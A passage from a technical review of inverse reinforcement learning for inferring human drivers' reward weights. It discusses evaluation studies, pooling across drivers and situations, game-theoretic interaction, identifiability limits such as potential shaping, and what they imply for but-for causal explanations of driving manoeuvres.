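With a simulated driver, researchers can choose the true reward and see whether a method finds it. Many of these tests don't compare the rewards directly. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers a direct comparison of reward values meaningless, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. It instead measures how well the best policy for the learned reward does under the true one. The results improved with more demonstrations.

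*Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also evaluates a method by the policy it recovers. Its simulated driver goes as fast as possible but avoids exceeding twice the speed of the traffic when a police car is within two car lengths. A method could do well on such a test after inferring the wrong reward, if the error did not affect behaviour in the simulated traffic.

A few tests do compare the recovered weights with the true ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) includes a simulated car that has to join a main road at a junction. After rescaling, the four true weights were 0.0017, 0.0003, 0 and 0.9980, and the recovered ones were 0.0401, 0.0174, 0 and 0.9424. The recovered weights correctly show that one metric dominates, but the first is about 24 times too large. That error would make no difference in most scenes, but it could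 give the wrong cause when the choice depends on how the driver trades the first metric against the last. The method also needs observations of the car while it is still learning to drive, and an investigator has no such record of an experienced driver.

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied brief corrections instead of complete drives. The simulated human cared a lot about avoiding traffic cones and somewhat less about avoiding puddles, and steered the car away when it got too close to a cone. The standard method changes each weight in proportion to how much the steering changed the corresponding metric. In one scene, the only way to avoid the cone led through a puddle, so the method also changed the weight on puddles, although the human had not meant to correct it.

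After four corrections, the error in the weights was 0.594, where zero means perfect recovery. The researchers then added remarks such as "Steer clear of the cone" and used a language model to infer which metrics each remark was about and how their weights should change. The error fell to 0.076. In a busier scene with four lanes and several cars, it was still 0.206. These results suggest that an investigator may learn more about a driver's weights from a short statement than from further recordings of similar manoeuvres, if the statement is honest.

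Another option is to report a range of possible values. Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers*, did this for the settings of a steering controller, which raise a similar problem to reward weights. They simulated a controller with known settings on 16 curves, added noise and calculated which settings could plausibly have produced the data. The true values of all 14 quantities they checked fell within the 95% intervals.

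Two of the settings could compensate for each other: the driver's preferred distance from the lane centre on a straight road, and how much that distance changed with the sharpness of a curve. For a real driver, the 95% interval for the first setting was 0.16 metres wide, but the interval for the preferred position on any of the curves was only 0.05 to 0.08 metres wide, because errors in the two settings largely cancelled out. Marschak's maxim applies here too, since the combination of settings that determined the driver's position was easier to estimate than the individual settings.

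An explainer with a similar range of reward weights could run the twin-world comparison for many values in that range and report how often the braking made a difference. Researchers could also test the answer directly with simulated drivers. They could record a driver with known weights, infer the weights from the recording, then remove one event and run the same driver again to check whether the inferred weights predicted what the driver did without it.

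## Do the weights stay the same across drivers, situations and moments?

A researcher fixes a simulated driver's weights, so they stay the same from scene to scene. Real drivers' weights differ from person to person, and one driver's weights may change between an empty road and a traffic queue. Anyone who infers weights from recordings therefore has to decide which recordings to pool.

| One set of weights for | What must stay constant | Main risk |
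|---|---|---|
| All drivers | Priorities from person to person | Describing an average driver who doesn't exist |
| Each driver | One person's priorities over time | Missing changes in mood or circumstances |
| Each kind of situation | Priorities whenever the situation recurs | Grouping situations that the driver treats differently |
| Each decision | Nothing beyond that decision | Treating a mistake as something the driver wanted |

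Finer divisions follow behaviour more closely, but each set of weights then rests on less data, and less remains to check it against.

Pooling drivers can give the wrong cause even with unlimited data. In the earlier lane-change example, the braking was a but-for cause only if the driver's speed weight was below 1/3. Suppose half the drivers on a road have a speed weight of 0.8 and half have 0.2. If a pooled fit gives them all 0.5, the resulting explanation will be that the braking made no difference to any of them, which is wrong for those with a weight of 0.2.

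### Differences between drivers

Huang and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage for individual weights over general ones (p < 0.001). They conclude that general weights capture what drivers have in common, while individual weights add personal preferences.

However, drivers also meet different traffic, so an impatient driver stuck behind a lorry may look patient. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026), a benchmark for personalised automated driving, reduces this problem by comparing driving styles within the same scenario. Its style measures varied less within a style than between styles.

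Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, tried several degrees of pooling. They used 270 recordings of cars at roundabouts, chosen because the drivers had little interaction with others, and kept 60 for testing. The metrics were acceleration, jerk and departure from a desired speed, which depended on the curve of the road. The average distance between predicted and real positions was:

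- 9.91 metres with one reward for all the recordings
- 8.67 metres with three rewards, each for a cluster of similar trajectories
- 6.46 metres with a reward for each training trajectory, averaged over the 19 trajectories most similar to the new one

Using only the most similar trajectory worked best with artificial data, but averaging over more trajectories reduced the error with real recordings. Sun and colleagues attribute the benefit of averaging to measurement noise and sparse data. A reward fitted to one real trajectory was therefore a poor guide even to similar driving.

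The researchers also asked ten students who knew about automated driving to watch 60 videos and choose whether the driver was trying to keep to a desired speed, trying to minimise acceleration, or showing no preference. The students' answers matched the clusters well. But because the videos showed trajectories simulated from the learned rewards, the answers suggest that people can recognise the styles these rewards produce, and are weaker evidence that the original drivers had those priorities. When the same students compared simulations with real drives, they generally thought the models with several rewards imitated the driver better.

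### Differences within one driver

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021) studied how one driver's weights vary. Their data came from a simulator in which "the driver", apparently a single person, followed another car through nine scenarios, 30 times each. The driver's speed varied noticeably even between runs of the same scenario.

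Researchers cut driving recordings into three-second segments, fitted weights to each segment and combined the results into a probability distribution. Their program predicted the driver's behaviour by drawing weights at random from this distribution. Its typical speed error on new runs was 1.43 metres per second, compared with 1.88 for a single reward function.

Variation in the weights may not explain all of this improvement. The new model also used different metrics for steady following, unsteady following and free driving, which isn't possible with a single reward. In steady following, it took the driver's preferred time gap from the same second of driving it was fitting, so the preference could shift to match the behaviour.

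A distribution can give a probabilistic answer, even though it doesn't show which weights the driver had at a particular moment. Suppose a driver's speed weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. In the lane-change example, the recorded manoeuvre does not narrow this range. The weight is below 1/3 in 58% of the range, so there is a 58% chance that the braking was a but-for cause.

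### Shared weights for pairs of riders

In their study of powered chairs, Morales and Ferreri tested whether weights transfer between drivers. They fitted the weights ten times, leaving out a different pair of drivers each time, and used the fitted weights to rank the options open to that pair. The option closest to what the driver did had an average rank of 0.898, where 1 is the top and 0.5 is chance. The averages for individual pairs ranged from 0.848 to 0.934.

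The published log-likelihoods imply that the model typically gave the driver's choice a probability of about 3.5%, whether or not the fit included that driver's pair. This supports using shared weights for these drivers. Equal weights gave the choice a probability of 2.3%, compared with 0.8% for choosing at random, so they account for about two thirds of the model's improvement over chance on the logarithmic scale. Much of the model's success must therefore come from its metrics and preferred values rather than the fitted weights.

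The conditions also made shared weights more likely. All ten pairs followed the same indoor route and were told to ride side by side while talking. The weights of motorists with different destinations and deadlines may differ more.

Even these drivers alternated every few seconds between a close diagonal formation, typically 0.65 metres apart sideways, and a wider one, typically 1.41 metres apart. Every pair spent between 38% and 60% of its time in the close formation, and position along the route explained less than a tenth of the variation. Separate weights for each pair would not have captured this switching. The planner had a single preferred separation, so in simulation its chairs stayed about 1.16 metres apart sideways, which falls between the drivers' two typical distances.

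Morales and Ferreri also had to change several fitted weights before using them in the planner. They had fitted the weights to separate instants, which cannot show effects that build up over a run, such as the chairs swapping sides or spinning on the spot. Weights that rank a driver's immediate options well may therefore fail to predict how the driver would have driven over the next half minute.

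### Weights that depend on the situation

An alternative is to let the weights vary according to a rule. *Driving Style Encoder* (2019) describes a neural network that calculates new reward weights each time an automated car replans. The method averages the weights over recent planning cycles to avoid abrupt changes. The paper focuses on urban driving where the car's objectives conflict, such as taking sharp curves and stopping at traffic lights.

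Such a rule could help with the impatient driver described earlier, whose speed weight rose when someone braked in front. An explainer could use the higher weight for the recorded world and the lower one for the world without the braking. But learning the rule would require recordings of that driver in both situations. And if the weights could depend on every detail of the scene, the reward would lose its main advantage over a policy, which is that it should stay the same when the traffic changes.

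Morales and Ferreri keep the weights constant and change the preferred values instead. For example, the preferred speed in their planner is lower on a curve, but the weight on departing from that speed stays the same. Varying the weights can also describe a driver who slows for bends, but it implies that the driver may care less about speed there, rather than that the driver wants to go more slowly.

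### Testing weights fitted to one decision

Howard fits new weights to each decision to capture the driver's motives at that instant. Weights fitted this way can rationalise almost any action. Suppose a driver brakes on an empty road, accelerates five seconds later and then brakes again. An explainer could infer that the driver wanted to go slowly, then fast, then slowly again. Each explanation would fit its action perfectly, and the driver's other actions could not count against it because each would have its own weights.

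An explainer therefore needs to test the weights on something else the driver did, for example by fitting them to a lane change and checking whether they predict how closely the driver followed other cars during the previous minute. If they don't, the driver's priorities may have changed, but the explainer needs evidence of that other than the failed prediction, because otherwise any failure could be attributed to a change in priorities.

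Another option is a compromise between individual and shared weights. The penalty described earlier, λ times the sum of the squared weights, pulls every weight towards zero. An explainer could instead penalise the squared differences from the average weights of many drivers:

λ × [(w₁ − average w₁)² + (w₂ − average w₂)² + …]

With only one manoeuvre, the estimates would stay near the average driver's weights unless the evidence against those weights was strong. The estimates would move towards the driver's own weights as more recordings of that driver were added.

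*Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested weights fitted to individual lane-change interactions. Li and colleagues divided each interaction into 50 three-second scenes, fitted the weights to 35 and tested them on the other 15. For lane changes that drivers had to make, the average error in the final position was 1.40 metres in the fitting scenes and 1.46 in the test scenes. Li and colleagues take this small difference as a sign that the model generalises well. But the interactions typically lasted about 15 seconds, so the scenes must overlap heavily. This weakens the test, as it did in Huang and colleagues' study.

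### When drivers respond to each other

Most of the examples so far treat other cars as part of the environment. In real traffic, drivers also act on what they expect others to do, so a driver who seems to prefer a longer headway may instead be reacting to a move they expect another driver to make.

Suppose driver A is following a car while another driver, D, travels in the next lane. A can close up or hang back.

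| A's action | Speed if D stays | Headway if D stays | Speed if D cuts in | Headway if D cuts in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close up | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hang back | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A hangs back, and D stays in lane. An explainer who considers only what D did will infer that A's speed weight is below 2/3, because when D stays in lane, hanging back scores higher only for such a driver. But a driver with a speed weight of 0.9 would also hang back if they thought there was more than a 31% chance that D would cut in.

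The mistake affects the causal explanation. Driver A, whose weight is 0.9, would have closed up if D had been absent, so D's presence was a but-for cause of the gap. The explainer, having inferred a lower weight, would conclude that A would have left the gap even without D.

Morales and Ferreri's results show how much assumptions about another driver can matter. When their model ignored the other driver's chair, its predictions of a driver's position three seconds ahead were wrong by 2.30 metres on average, worse than the 2.01 metres from choosing among the options at random. Under each of four assumptions about how the other driver would behave, the average error was between 1.60 and 1.76 metres.

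*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) found that such assumptions can also change the inferred weights. It used recordings of cars merging and modelled how far ahead each driver reasons about the other's response. In a model where both drivers reasoned in the same way, the weights for both cars favoured safety and comfort. In a model where they could reason differently, one car's weights still favoured safety and comfort. The other car's weights fell into two groups over 15 fits with random starting values, one favouring safety and the other progress. The true weights were unknown, so the researchers could only compare how well the models reproduced other interactions.

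A driver may act to find out what someone else will do. Li and colleagues analyse a car that slowed before changing lane on US Highway 101. Their basic model, which had no reward for communication, predicted that the driver would stay in lane and speed up. They then added a reward for "inquiry", or drawing an informative response from the other driver. Slowing down had a slightly lower self-interest reward than the basic model's choice (4.06 against 4.18) but a higher inquiry reward (1.78 against 0.91). The new model correctly predicted the slowdown.

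This explanation is plausible, although a driver who slowed to line up with a gap could have moved in the same way. The weight on inquiry averaged close to zero across the lane changes in the study, but it varied more between drivers than the weight on signalling their own intentions did. A single set of weights for everyone could therefore miss a motive that matters a great deal to some drivers.

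### Inferring rewards in games

Game theory can model drivers who each take the others' choices into account. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) applies it to cut-ins in the highD recordings. One driver can cut in or stay in lane, and the other can yield or carry on. Both choose with some randomness, as in maximum-entropy IRL.

If p is the probability that the other driver yields, the expected reward for cutting in should be:

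p × (reward if the other yields) + (1 − p) × (reward if the other carries on)

In three of Song's four models, however, the two rewards are equal. The value of p then makes no difference, and the prediction doesn't depend on the other driver's response. These three include the most successful models, so their results don't show that modelling the interaction helped.

The model with the highest precision was correct for 51.0% of the cut-ins it predicted, but it found only 24.0% of the real ones. Another found 49.0%, with a precision of 42.0%. Song compares the models with an earlier one based on physical formulas, which had a precision of only 4.4%. That is a weak benchmark, because random guesses would have had a precision of about 21.5%, the share of cases that were cut-ins. Always predicting that the driver would stay would have been right 78.5% of the time, more often than any of the models,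 but would have missed every cut-in.

Song also interprets the weights as drivers' priorities. In the simplest model, the weights on safety when cutting in, and on comfort and efficiency when staying, were all 2.000, the maximum the fitting procedure allowed. The data evidently favoured large positive weights, but because of the limit, the results can't show how large they would have been or which mattered most.

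Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) combine shared and individual weights in *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction*. They used recordings from two American intersections without traffic lights. All drivers shared weights for reaching a goal, smoothness, efficiency and safety, and each driver had an additional weight that multiplied the safety term. During training, a program improved each car's plan in turn while holding the others fixed, aiming for a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver could do better by changing only their own plan.

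All the shared weights started at 1 and finished between 0.99 and 1.02. Chen and colleagues explain that they had already put the terms on similar scales and that only the weights' proportions matter, so changing any one weight brought no benefit. The weights could also have stayed near 1 because the data had little influence on them. Retraining from unequal starting values would help distinguish these explanations.

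The individual weights varied more and, as expected, safety weights were lower for cars that were moving faster or accelerating harder. When the researchers removed these weights, the average error at one intersection rose from 0.248 to 0.259 metres, and the error after three seconds rose from 0.37 to 0.41 metres. These errors are small partly because the model received each car's goal position. Without it, the average error was 0.84 metres even with individual weights.

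The link with speed is weak evidence about personality. A neural network calculated each individual weight partly from one second of the car's past movement, so the network already had information about speed. A car's speed might also have depended on whether it was giving way or had a clear path. Each scene lasted only four seconds, so a low safety weight could reflect the driver's personality or just their position at the junction. Recordings of the same people at several junctions, sometimes giving way and sometimes not, could separate the effects of personality and position.

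## How much of a reward can observed behaviour reveal?

Extra recordings can distinguish between two explanations only if the explanations imply different behaviour in the recorded scenes. Suppose driver A is behind a lorry in the right lane. When a slow car, C, leaves the left lane, the road there becomes clear and A moves into that lane. A may have wanted clear road, or may just like the left lane.

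The table gives the rewards for both possibilities. One driver puts a weight of 1 on clear road, which is scored from 0 to 1. The other puts a weight of 0.6 on being in the left lane.

| Situation | A's action | Clear road | Left lane | Reward if A values clear road | Reward if A values the left lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C leaves | Stay right | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| C leaves | Move left | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
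| C remains | Stay right | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| C remains | Move left | 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Both drivers move left once C has gone. If C had remained, the driver who values clear road would have stayed behind the lorry, but the driver who values the left lane would have moved over anyway. C's departure is therefore a but-for cause of the lane change only for the driver who values clear road.

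Moving left scores 0.6 higher than the alternative under both rewards, so the maximum-entropy formula gives it a probability of 65% under both. No amount of this data could single out one reward, which is a problem of identifiability. If C were still in the lane, the probabilities would differ, at 40% and 65%.

Watching A next to a blocked lane would resolve the ambiguity in this example. But even an observer who has watched a driver in every possible situation can't fully determine the driver's reward.

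### Changing a reward without changing behaviour

Doubling all the weights or adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which action is best, so neither can affect the result of a but-for test on a driver who picks the best action.

In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described a less obvious change called potential shaping. It applies to agents who plan several steps ahead and discount later rewards, so that a reward one step later counts only γ times as much, where γ is a number below 1. Shaping assigns an arbitrary number Φ to every situation and changes the reward for each step:

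new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

Suppose a plan leads from situation 0 to situation 1, then 2, and so on. The changes add up to:

[γΦ(1) − Φ(0)] + γ[γΦ(2) − Φ(1)] + γ²[γΦ(3) − Φ(2)] + …

The γΦ(1) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(1) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(0). All the driver's plans start in situation 0, so their totals change by the same amount and the same plan remains best.

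For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 1 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere. The new reward adds 0.9 for entering the left lane and subtracts 1 for leaving it. A driver who moves left and returns one step later gains 0.9 and then loses 1. Discounted by one step, that loss is 0.9, so it cancels the gain. If the driver stays in the left lane, the new reward subtracts 0.1 per step, which also cancels the 0.9 in the long run.

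The shaped reward therefore predicts exactly the same driving as the original. But someone reading it as a list of motives would conclude that the driver enjoys entering the left lane and dislikes leaving it. Shaping can make the teleological part of an explanation wrong without affecting the causal part.

### A perfectly known policy

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out exactly how much of the reward a policy leaves undetermined. They assume the observer knows the probability and consequences of every action in every situation, the discount factor γ, and the randomness of the agent's choices, λ. The agent chooses as in maximum-entropy IRL but looks ahead.

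Let v be the value of a situation, meaning the total reward the agent expects from there on (with a bonus for randomness). Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can pick any values at all for v, and there will be exactly one reward that produces both those values and the observed policy:

reward for an action = λ × log(probability of the action) + v(present situation) − γ × average v(next situation)

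With 100 situations and three actions, a reward consists of 300 numbers. The policy provides only 200 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. This leaves 100 of the reward's numbers undetermined, one for each situation.

If every value is set to zero, the reward for each action is λ times the logarithm of its probability. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it fits any policy perfectly. It describes a driver who wants only to do what they usually do. If roadworks closed the left lane a kilometre ahead, this reward would predict that the driver keeps moving left as often as before, because it doesn't depend on the consequences of an action.

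According to Cao and colleagues, the ambiguity arises because an action's appeal combines its immediate reward with the value of the situation it leads to. We can infer from the policy how the totals for different actions compare, but not how much of each total comes from each part. In the opening example, A may like the left lane for itself or for the road it leads to.

They also point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume that the agent is short-sighted. SimCARSv2 has a similar limitation, because it plans one action at a time and scores the car's situation at the end. A positive weight on final headway could mean that the driver finds a large gap comfortable or wants room to build up speed and overtake. If a solid line made overtaking illegal, only the driver who wanted comfort would still have a reason to keep the gap.

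### Learning from a second environment

The ambiguity shrinks if the observer sees agents pursue the same reward under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two agents with the same reward are enough to determine that reward up to a constant, provided that the agents differ sufficiently in their discount factors or their dynamics (the rules that determine what happens after each action). With three actions and 100 situations, the two policies give 300 equations for 200 unknown values. If enough of these equations are independent, only the constant remains undetermined.

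A driver could provide such data by driving the same road before and after roadworks, or in dry and icy weather. The proof requires the reward to stay the same, but a real driver's priorities may change. Using different discount factors would be harder, because the observer would have to find two drivers who want the same things but differ in patience, and know how patient each is.

A deadline can sometimes take the place of a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour over a limited period can determine the reward up to a constant. The reward must stay the same throughout the period, the observer must know the value of each possible final situation, and the available actions must lead to varied enough sequences of situations. On a motorway, the deadline might be the driver's exit. A driver who likes the left lane for its own sake would tend to stay there until close to the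 exit, while one who only wanted to pass a lorry would have less reason to. The observer would need to know which exit the driver was aiming for and how much missing it mattered to them.

### Which questions can tolerate the ambiguity?

Some uses of a reward don't require the true one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) compare the set of rewards that can't be distinguished using a given source of data with the set that are interchangeable for a given use. As with Marschak's maxim, the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question at hand.

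Their results, together with later ones by Skalse and Abate, give different answers for different purposes:

| Purpose | Does full knowledge of the policy in one environment suffice? |
|---|---|
| Finding the driver's best plan in the same environment | Yes |
| Ranking all the driver's possible plans in the same environment | Yes if the driver's choices vary in the assumed way, but usually not if the driver always picks the best |
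| Predicting the driver's plan under different dynamics | Not in general |
| Stating what the driver values for its own sake | No, because of shaping |

The second row implies that an imperfect driver can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. A driver who always picks the best action shows only which action is best, while one who picks it 65% of the time also shows how much better it is. This depends on the randomness having exactly the assumed form, and on having enough data to measure the probabilities precisely.

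Asking the driver certain questions could reveal more than observing their driving. Skalse and colleagues analyse comparisons in which a person picks the better of two fragments of behaviour, making more mistakes when the two are close in value. With infinite data, these comparisons determine the reward for every physically possible step, ruling out even the changes to the reward that shaping allows. The fragments can be any length, including a single step, so the comparisons can separate what a person likes about a step from what it leads to. For example, an investigator could ask A to choose between a clip that ends on clear road in the right lane and one that ends behind a slow car in the left lane. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each resolves something that the other leaves open.

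### Does removing one car's action change the dynamics?

Other cars are part of a driver's environment, so the effect of A's actions depends on what they do. If C stays in the left lane, moving left no longer leads to clear road. Whether this counts as a change in dynamics depends on what the description of a situation includes.

Suppose the state includes the position and speed of every car, and the other drivers follow fixed rules. Removing C's departure puts A in a different state without changing the rules. An observer who knew A's whole policy could look up what A does there, and every reward that fitted the policy would predict the same action. An investigator with a recording of one manoeuvre doesn't know the whole policy, as the opening example shows.

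The twin-world comparison changes the dynamics as well as the situation. It makes C continue its previous action whatever else happens, overriding the rule C normally follows. For a driver who plans around C's likely reactions, the same action in the same situation now leads to a different result, so knowing the whole policy would no longer guarantee the right answer.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove how bad the problem can get when rewards depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. Their example is an agent on a slippery grid. When the agent tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right.

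Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1. If each move left earns the negative of the matching move right, no behaviour on the slippery grid can distinguish the two rewards. When the grid is no longer slippery, trying to go right always moves the agent straight right, which earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, so the two rewards send the agent in opposite directions.

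In traffic, uncertainty about other drivers has the same effect as slipperiness on the grid. A driver who signals may be let in or shut out, so the policy reveals only the appeal of signalling averaged over both outcomes. If no action ever leads to an outcome, its reward could take any value. This is why SimCARSv2 could not determine a collision weight from a scene in which no simulated action led to a crash.

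The general theorem covers all the standard models of choice in IRL. Skalse and Abate use a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how differently two rewards rank the agent's possible policies. If the dynamics change in even one situation, then for any true reward, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include some that are the maximum distance of 1 apart in the new environment. This holds however similar the two environments are.

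They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, using shaping. Suppose a driver can go straight to a destination or take a detour. A shaped reward adds 0.9X for entering the detour and subtracts X one step later. These cancel if the discount factor is 0.9, but at 0.89 they leave the detour with a gain of 0.01X. If the driver prefers the direct route by 1 point, setting X to 101 makes the detour look better.

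### Nearly fitting two experts

The example also shows that a reward may have to be extreme before a small change reverses a prediction. If ordinary preferences are worth about 1 point, an investigator who rules out bonuses as large as 101 points can rule out that reversal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for rewards of limited size and agents whose choices include some randomness, assuming that every situation occurs often enough to provide information. Under these conditions, a reward inferred from one expert works nearly as well in any environment whose dynamics are close enough to the original.

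This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which places no limit on the size of the rewards. It suggests that removing a light touch on the brakes is safer for an explainer than removing a car that blocks a lane, because the first change affects the consequences of A's actions less. Even then, a small error in the predicted rewards can reverse the answer if A's decision was close.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that a second environment may help much less than Cao and colleagues' theorem suggests. In their counterexample, an agent can be in one of two states and has two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. They consider two experts:

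- The first expert has a 75% chance of being in state 0 next, whatever it does.
- The second has a 25% chance, except that one action in state 0 raises the chance slightly.

The experts have almost no influence over what happens, so their choices reveal almost nothing about what they want. The exact opposite of the true reward fits the first expert's behaviour perfectly and the second's nearly perfectly. The two environments differ in the way required to identify the reward, but the difference is too slight to detect with a finite number of recordings.

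In a third environment, where actions have more influence, an agent that follows the opposite reward earns about 4.81 less than the best possible total. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step would add up to 10 with the same discount factor.

In a traffic jam, a driver who wants to go fast and one who wants to dawdle behave almost alike, because neither can go fast. Recordings of the jam could therefore mislead an investigator trying to infer what each driver wants, and recordings from a second, slightly different jam would barely help. On an open road, the first driver would go fast and the second would dawdle.

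What matters, then, is how different the environments are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with an angle, θ, which is zero if the two environments leave some of the same ambiguity in place (other than the constant). When two experts nearly fit a reward, the guaranteed limit on its error in any new environment is proportional to:

(error in fitting the experts) / sin²(θ/2)

For small angles, halving the angle makes the limit four times worse. A test of this idea used simulated agents on a windy grid, where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger wind made the two environments differ more, and the inferred rewards then worked better under a south wind and with the agent's controls switched around.

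The guarantee is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.9, two actions, and rewards no larger than the parameter that sets the randomness of the agent's choices, two factors in the formula together multiply the fitting error by about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst case. Their simulations used 1,000 to 1,000,000 demonstrations from each expert, far more than any investigator is likely to have for one driver.

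### Counterfactuals that do not need the reward

Economists who model repeated decisions by people who look ahead, which they call dynamic discrete choice, have a partial answer to these results. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) as showing that the data can determine some counterfactuals even when they do not determine the reward. Rawat and Rust also quote a conclusion that calls for caution "while leaving room for optimism".

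In the opening example, if a new penalty takes 0.7 off the reward for moving left and nothing else changes, moving left is now worth 0.3 and staying 0.4 to the driver who values clear road. For the driver who values the left lane, the figures are −0.1 and 0. Both would stay behind the lorry, by the same margin of 0.1, so an analyst can predict the effect of the penalty without knowing which of the two drivers A is.

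Two rewards that differ only by shaping also predict the same behaviour after the analyst adds the same known amount to both for a given action, because they still differ only by shaping. This requires that the dynamics stay the same and that the analyst know the size of the change in units of reward, which would be difficult for a fine in euros.

Removing a car's action is usually a different kind of change, because it alters where A's actions lead. The economists' result therefore doesn't justify but-for tests in general. But it does mean that an explainer should check whether a particular counterfactual is determined before giving up on it. For example, it is determined whatever the weights are if one action in the altered world is better than the others on every metric.

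Another method from economics is to choose one action, called the anchor action, and assume its reward in every situation. This supplies exactly the numbers that the policy does not determine. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments and can stop at any time. The researchers assumed that stopping is final and has a reward of zero, which let them separate readers' enjoyment of one chapter from their hope of better ones later.

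Drivers on a motorway have no such exit option. The reward for holding speed and staying in lane depends on the traffic ahead, so that action is not a suitable anchor either. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong counterfactual.

### What does a short list of metrics buy?

Howard's reward has only five weights and a constant, whereas the theorems by Cao and colleagues and by Skalse and Abate allow a separate number for every action in every situation. Having so few weights removes much of the ambiguity, because it rules out most shaped versions of a reward, which add bonuses that no combination of speed, headway, lane and collision metrics can reproduce.

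Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards can avoid some of their negative results. In their example, each reward is zero for every step except one, so no two rewards differ by shaping and the theorem about discount factors no longer applies. But the restriction helps only if the restricted set contains the true reward and the method always returns a reward from that set.

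Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which a restriction of this kind helped. Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. A method that imitated the demonstrations failed completely. Adversarial IRL, which separates the reward from a learned shaping term, produced a reward that the robot could use to learn to crawl in a new way. The proof behind the method requires predictable dynamics and a reward that depends only on the situation, but drivers may also care about the actions themselves, such as how sharply they have to brake.

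A short list of metrics also reduces the data needed to estimate the weights. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed set of metrics, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. Four times as many trajectories would therefore roughly halve the error itself. The paper also proves that no method can do much better when the metrics are right and the dynamics are predictable.

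However, their measure of error gives more importance to combinations of weights that have a strong influence on behaviour in the recorded environment. Combinations with no influence there count for nothing. In the opening example, let a be the weight on clear road and b the weight on the left lane. After C leaves, moving left beats staying by:

(1.0a + b) − 0.4a = 0.6a + b

More recordings of this scene can determine 0.6a + b more precisely, but they can never determine a and b separately. If C had remained, the reward for moving left would have exceeded the reward for staying by b − 0.4a, a different combination of a and b. The error by this measure could therefore fall to zero while the but-for question remained unanswered.

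The analyst could remove the ambiguity by dropping one metric. If only clear road is on the list, a must be 1, and the analyst concludes that C's departure caused the lane change. If only the left lane is on the list, b must be 0.6, and the analyst concludes that C's departure did not cause it. Both lists fit the recordings perfectly, so the answer depends entirely on which list the analyst chose. An analyst who uses a short list therefore assumes that it includes everything the driver cares about, and that the driver values these things in themselves and not as a means to something else.

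### Acting on the whole set of rewards

If several rewards fit, a program can keep all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call these rewards the feasible set. They consider how a machine should act in a new environment when it has demonstrations from an old one and no further information. They divide existing methods into three groups:

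- Best-case methods pick any reward from the set and hope that it is the right one.
- Worst-case methods choose the policy with the smallest possible loss under the least favourable reward in the set.
- Average-case methods choose the policy with the smallest average loss over the set.

Lazzati and Metelli consider the best-case approach too optimistic, and the worst-case approach often too cautious and hard to compute. They propose an average-case method that plans with the average reward (the centroid) of a bounded part of the set. A plan's total, averaged over many rewards, equals its total under the average reward, so the program needs to plan only once. They derive a formula for the centroid and an efficient way to estimate it from recordings.

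In the opening example, suppose that many recordings have established that 0.6a + b = 0.6. If neither weight is negative, a can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and b is 0.6 − 0.6a. The centroid is the middle of this range, a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. With C still in the lane, these weights give a reward of 0.3 for moving left and 0.2 for staying, so moving left is the better choice at the centroid. The worst-case method also selects moving left, because it could lose at most 0.4, while staying could lose as much as 0.6.

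Using the centroid is a reasonable way for a machine to choose an action when it is unsure what A wants. An explainer, however, needs to know what A would have done, and the centroid does not establish that. If A's true weights are a = 1 and b = 0, A would have stayed behind the lorry, and an explanation based on the centroid would wrongly rule out C's departure as a cause.

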